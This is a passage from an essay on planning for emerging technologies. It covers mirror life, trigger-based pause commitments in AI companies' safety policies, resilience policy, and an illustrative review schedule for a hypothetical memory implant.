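The scientists' case is an extrapolation from known biology, and the Singapore organisers admit that it is not settled science. Nobody can confirm the worst predictions without creating the organism. The case for restraint is still much stronger than an argument from mere possibility, because the scientists described a mechanism, supported it with existing experiments, and published it for others to criticise. The benefits of a mirror organism are also small, since mirror-image molecules have medical uses but the organism itself has hardly any. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone" agrees it is a very bad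 idea. However, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that prevention is proving difficult.

The main dispute is over where restraint should begin. A ban on the finished mirror organism might come too late, while a ban on mirror molecules would stop useful medical research. The Singapore organisers prefer scrutiny that increases as research gets closer to an organism that can reproduce.

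Waiting for a trigger looks especially unsuitable for mirror life. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Homeland Security News Wire's summary of another RAND report, predicts few reliable early warnings and says the first success might also be the point at which defence becomes impossible. It also rejects secrecy, because the materials and skills are already spread around the world, and calls for the United States to work openly with China. Supporters of restraint on mirror life cannot hope to keep results within four friendly countries, as Szilárd could.

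### Why successes are hard to credit

If planners act and no disaster follows, either they prevented one or there was never going to be one. Suppose planners adopt a plan for a danger that has a 10 per cent chance of being real, and no disaster follows. If the danger is real, it causes a disaster 50 per cent of the time without the plan and 10 per cent of the time with it.

The chance of this quiet outcome was 99 per cent (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9). The chance that the plan prevented a disaster was 4 per cent (0.1 × 0.4). So given that nothing happened, there is only about a 4 per cent chance that the plan was the reason, even though it removed four-fifths of the risk. The calm is not proof that the plan worked or that it was a waste.

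A fairer test is whether the plan's steps worked as intended. At Asilomar everyone observed the moratorium and laboratories adopted the guidelines, but one of the main precautions was a strain of bacteria that supposedly couldn't survive in the wild, and it turned out to be hardier than its designers believed. Planners can check such results within a few years. With mirror life, they can already check whether funders refuse proposals and whether laboratories drop the goal, though not yet whether the warning prevented anything.

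### Triggers in AI developers' safety policies

AI companies have made the best-known commitments tied to triggers. In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a policy of testing its systems for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Each time a system's abilities crossed a set threshold, the policy required stronger safeguards. Anthropic pledged to pause the development of more powerful systems whenever the required safeguards were not ready.

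This kind of promise is attractive because people who disagree about dates can still accept it. A sceptic who expects no system to reach the threshold for 20 years thinks the promise will impose no burden until then, while someone who expects a system to reach it next year gets a safeguard.

The difficulties came as AI systems approached the thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to a new system, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out from its tests that the system had reached a threshold. This was a cautious response to an unclear result, but the result showed that the trigger was harder to observe than it had seemed on paper.

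In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Instead, it promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports. The company argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the ability to do useful safety research. It added that tests often gave ambiguous results, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could not achieve the strongest safeguards alone.

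Critics replied that a promise is of little use if the company can withdraw it when keeping it becomes expensive. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told *Time* that the change suggested Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for managing risk were not keeping up with AI's abilities. He liked the greater openness but worried that, without firm thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

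Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious and resembles Joliot's. A lone pause may badly hurt the company and barely delay the technology. But this was as foreseeable in 2023 as in 2026. If a pause makes sense only when rivals also pause, the original promise should have included that condition. OpenAI included a similar condition in its 2025 policy, reserving the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a promise is more honest but weaker, because each company can wait for the others.

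A trigger can also fail because of its wording. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, describes artificial cells that range from chemical mixtures unable to reproduce to entities with a genome. It is unclear where along that range a rule that covers only "organisms" would start to apply. Tucholski prefers to judge systems by what they can do and where people will use them.

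Before the trigger occurs, a planner should settle who decides whether it has happened, what they do if the evidence is unclear, who pays, and who can change the rule. If the people who benefit from ignoring the trigger can also rewrite it, the commitment is only a statement of what they currently intend.

### Resilience under any forecast

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to change society as electricity did, over decades and with people in control. Others expect much faster change, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can assign reliable probabilities to the disasters in dispute, so they recommend policies that help whichever view is right.

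"AI as Normal Technology" argues that policy should aim mainly for resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. Measures that build resilience include better defences against cyberattacks, protection for whistleblowers, accident reporting, and more technical expertise in government. The paper also calls for research that reduces uncertainty about AI's effects. It opposes restricting powerful AI to a few developers, arguing that if AI is a normal technology, this would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few systems whose failure would affect them all.

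This approach avoids the trigger's main weakness, because nobody has to agree that a threshold has been crossed. A hospital with good backups is safer against today's criminals and against a more capable AI system. The approach also makes sense because long-range forecasts have been too unreliable to justify an expensive plan for one particular date.

But resilience depends on society surviving the first failures and learning from them. People who warn about mirror life, and some who fear advanced AI, argue that there might be no second chance. The dispute between resilience and restraint is therefore partly about whether society could recover from the first serious accident. If it could, resilience is usually the better use of money. When recovery is uncertain, resilience is still worth having, but planners also need a way to prevent the accident.

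Some measures that people call resilient would be useful only in some futures. For example, a rule about open access to AI systems could help if defenders gain most from those systems, but do harm if attackers do. A planner should consider what a measure would achieve under each forecast, and count it as useful in many futures only if it would work well in most of them.

### Whether planning makes the technology more likely

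Nordmann and Rip complained that ethical debate makes a technology's promises more believable. Sociologists have studied more broadly how such promises influence a technology's development. In the 1990s Harro van Lente described how a promise turns into an obligation. Researchers promise a result to win support, funders set targets based on it, and rival groups join in to avoid falling behind. In 2006 Mads Borup and colleagues reviewed this research and concluded that expectations help create the future they describe, because they attract money and coordinate people's work.

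The history of AI offers some evidence that warning about a technology can speed it up. By 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky had spent about two decades warning that artificial general intelligence could kill everyone. That year Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggested that Yudkowsky might have done more than anyone to speed up the technology's development. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding, and been important in the decision to start OpenAI. OpenAI's founders presented it as a safer alternative to other developers, and former OpenAI staff who were worried about safety later founded Anthropic.

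Altman's remark is the opinion of one person with a stake in the matter, and the sociological studies are mostly case histories. The studies show that expectations can attract money, but not how much any particular warning attracted. Companies also had commercial reasons to build AI once it began to work.

A planner can still estimate how much planning would have to raise the chance of arrival to cancel its own benefit. In the earlier example, the technology has a 10 per cent chance of arriving, and planning averts 20 of the 100 units of loss if it does. Without planning, the average loss is 10. If planning also raises the chance of arrival to 11 per cent, the average loss is 8.8 (0.11 × 80), so planning averts 1.2 units on average instead of 2. If it raises the chance to 12.5 per cent, the average loss is 10 again, so planning averts nothing on average, even before counting its cost. This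 leaves out any benefits of the technology, which would also become more likely.

The effect is probably largest for an obscure technology with a few possible backers, such as AGI in 2010. It is probably tiny for AI today, because one ministry's report barely changes what investors already believe.

Warnings can also discourage research. The scientists who warned about mirror life included people who had wanted to create it, and their report gave others reasons not to try. Whether a warning encourages or discourages research may depend partly on its message. Describing AI as immensely powerful and likely to arrive soon gives ambitious investors a reason to build it first. Hardly anyone stands to profit from a mirror organism, though RAND's researchers worry that someone might want one as a weapon.

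Silence also has a drawback, because it leaves the subject to promoters. It is better to plan without promoting the technology. Parker and colleagues recommend that governments be transparent, choose analogies carefully and anticipate misunderstandings. A planner can also say how likely the technology is each time it comes up, describe what is still missing, and keep the budget for preparing separate from the budget for building.

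### A review schedule for the memory implant

Planning programmes rarely have a rule for ending. Planning for molecular manufacturing lapsed, and nobody had said in advance what evidence should end it. Other programmes survive because their staff can always find a reason to continue. Planners can avoid both problems by writing the closing rules at the start, before anyone's job depends on the programme continuing.

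For example, a health ministry might plan for an implant that lets a healthy adult memorise twice as much in a day and still remember it a month later. The evidence does not yet support any arrival date, so the ministry begins with monitoring, which takes one official ten working days a year from January 2027. The thresholds, costs and lead times below are invented.

| Question to check every January | Position at the end of 2026 |
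|---|---|
| What is the largest memory gain in people, and how long did it last? | About 35 per cent on picture tests, in short experiments on a few epilepsy patients |
| Has an independent team found a similar gain? | Another team got about 15 per cent by stimulating a different region |
| Has anyone tested an implant on healthy people's memory? | No |
| Who has money and staff for this stated aim? | The first review has to find out |
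| Did last year's predictions come true? | None yet; the official writes the first ones in 2027, with probabilities |

The triggers for doing more depend on lead time. Suppose the ministry needs three years to write licensing rules, and an implant takes at least six years to go from its first trial in healthy people to the market. If the ministry starts when that trial begins, it has at least three years to spare. But surgeons might offer healthy people a device approved only for patients, which could bypass the trial in healthy people. Expected approval for patients therefore has to be a trigger too, and the ministry has to start writing the rules before that approval is granted.

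| Event | What the ministry does |
|---|---|
| Two independent teams each report a gain of at least 20 per cent that lasts six months, in trials of 100 or more patients | Pays for an outside review and makes a first arrival estimate |
| A company begins its final trial of a memory implant for patients | Starts writing rules for use in healthy people |
| Any country permits a trial in healthy adults | Starts the rules if it has not already done so, and budgets for inspectors |
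| Two trials of that size find no lasting gain | Cuts the review to once every three years |
| No funded group has had this aim for five years | Closes the programme |
| General rules for medical devices come to cover use by healthy people | Passes the file to the device regulator and closes the programme |
| 31 December 2036 arrives without any trigger for doing more | Closes the programme, unless an outside reviewer finds new evidence for renewing it |

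The ministry should test its triggers against past events before adopting them. A looser trigger, such as any study that reports a 30 per cent gain, would have been met in 2018, and the ministry would then have spent eight years preparing for a device that still does not exist. Requiring two large trials makes a false alarm much less likely but delays the warning. That delay is acceptable only because writing the rules takes less time than developing the implant.

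Someone outside the programme should decide whether a trigger has occurred. The official can propose changes to the list of triggers, but they take effect a year later, so nobody can move a threshold just as the evidence reaches it. When the programme closes, the official leaves a two-page record of the definition, the evidence and the events that would justify reopening the programme.
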